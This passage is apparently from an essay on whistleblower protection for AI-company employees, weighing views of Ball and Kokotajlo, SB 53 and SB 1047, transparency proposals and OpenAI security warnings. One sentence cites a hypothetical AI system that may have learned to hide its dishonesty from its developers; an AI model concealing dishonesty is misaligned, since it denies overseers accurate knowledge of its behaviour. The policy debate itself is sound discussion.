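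The harder question is what an employee may do when an office receives her report and does nothing. Wiblin expects there will often be no time to wait for governments to act. He wants employees to object loudly, sometimes resign and speak publicly, and he wants journalists to uncover what companies would rather keep private. A moderate can reply that nobody can take back a leak, and that an employee who is wrong about the danger may still have given useful information to a competitor or a hostile state.

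Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows that a public warning doesn't have to reveal any secrets. Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* notes that he released no internal documents and identified no actual harm, yet he started a viral debate. Outsiders learn from such a warning what an insider believes, but they get no new facts about any particular model, so someone who already doubted Coxon's judgement had little reason to change their mind.

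Ball worried that disclosing too many technical secrets would harm national security and remove the incentive to invest. He accepted that an employee often cannot prove her claim without revealing such secrets, so he wanted her to take it privately to a government office. The TIME article takes the same approach and also proposes letting companies announce new capabilities anonymously.

Pessimists have since asked for much more. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, from Kokotajlo's group, considers who should see companies' algorithmic secrets and who should have real-time access to their data centres, as part of a deal between the United States and China that would not depend on trust. *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that full openness would make rules for AI far simpler to work out and enforce. At present, evaluators such as METR must justify each piece of information before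 publishing it.

But the two camps' views on secrecy overlap. Ball had fought to protect open-source AI because he feared that a few institutions would control the technology. Kokotajlo had once opposed releasing the most powerful models openly, but he told the podcast that he had come to see the idea more favorably for similar reasons.

The TIME article does not propose paying whistleblowers, and doing so would probably strain the alliance. Suppose a reward raised the chance of a report to 60% if there was danger and 20% if there wasn't. The pessimist, who puts the chance of danger at 50%, would expect three true reports for every false one, while the moderate, who puts it at 5%, would expect about six false reports for every true one. They could agree about how employees respond to money and still disagree about whether the scheme was worthwhile.

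Ball and Kokotajlo disagreed about whether transparency was enough or only a first step. Ball thought that AI companies should largely govern themselves for the next couple of years. He hoped new private institutions would manage the risks, and compared them to insurance, which developed over centuries as merchants looked for ways to cope with lost ships. Kokotajlo wanted regulation that would move decisions about the most advanced AI from companies to governments, and he valued transparency partly because it would help officials write better rules later. When the host asked about compulsory outside inspection during training, Kokotajlo was entirely in favour. Ball did not rule it out but preferred private arrangements.

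Anthropic also calls transparency a "practical first step", but says that any second step should depend on the evidence transparency produces. Those who want an international halt see whistleblower protection only as a way to enforce it. The two camps can therefore support the same bill and still oppose each other over later legislation.

### The objection that protection changes little

Some of the strongest doubts about whistleblower protection come from its supporters. Kokotajlo called it "definitely not a total solution", because a company might push out everyone who would speak up, or keep them away from important decisions. Ball admitted that the law could give companies an incentive to do this. He was betting that about 250 people matter at these companies, that many of them have high integrity, and that their employers cannot do without them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees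 Should Unionize* also relies on these employees being hard to replace, and OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026 count against both arguments.

Companies can also listen to a warning and continue as before. Platformer described a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter in which the company hired idealistic people to build safeguards, gradually lost interest in their work, and eliminated the team in a reorganisation when some of them spoke out. A whistleblower who lost her job this way would have to show that her report contributed to the decision, which is difficult when the whole team was cut.

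The Indian Express's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that employees were telling OpenAI's leaders that its security was too weak before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Staff also warned the board, so silence was clearly not the problem. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. In October 2026, federal agents arrested a former OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

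These employees could report concerns only to people inside the company. The federal whistleblower bill would let someone in their position report a security lapse to a regulator or a member of Congress. No such law can make the recipient act, so pessimists are right that protection also requires an office competent to handle the reports. That is a reason to create the office as well as pass the bill, since the office would learn much less without insiders.

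Legal protection may also encourage employees to report concerns by making it clear that they can do so lawfully, an effect the fraud studies do not measure. When Kokotajlo was leaving OpenAI, some people advised him to sign the exit agreement and criticise the company anyway, saying it would not dare to sue. He refused, partly because he wanted to be someone who obeys the law. He thought many employees would take concerns to the government if this were clearly legal, even if they could still lose their jobs, and would stay silent if it were not. Ball likewise put protection from lawsuits first. If they are right, a law that plainly permits reporting could matter more than one that promises reinstatement, and it would be easier to write.

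### The objection that existing law is enough

Other critics, such as the business groups that opposed SB 53's protections, think laws covering reports of illegal conduct are enough. SB 53 has strengthened their argument, because employees can now report a company for breaking its own safety framework as an ordinary violation of law. A moderate who wanted only a check on companies' promises could reasonably say that California now has one and that the extra right to report dangers adds little.

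A company can keep every promise and still release something dangerous, because companies write their own frameworks and nobody can promise in advance to handle a problem that nobody has foreseen. Saunders therefore considered it one of SB 1047's most important features that employees could report a risk of critical harm even if no law had been broken and no harm had yet occurred. In Kokotajlo's example of a system that may have learned to hide its dishonesty, the team might have followed its framework exactly, and an employee who could report only broken promises would have nothing to report.

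Ball accepted this too, although he had opposed SB 1047 and preferred self-government. The TIME article calls for protecting employees who report "violations of the law or extreme risks". In most places, existing law still does not protect employees who report extreme risks.
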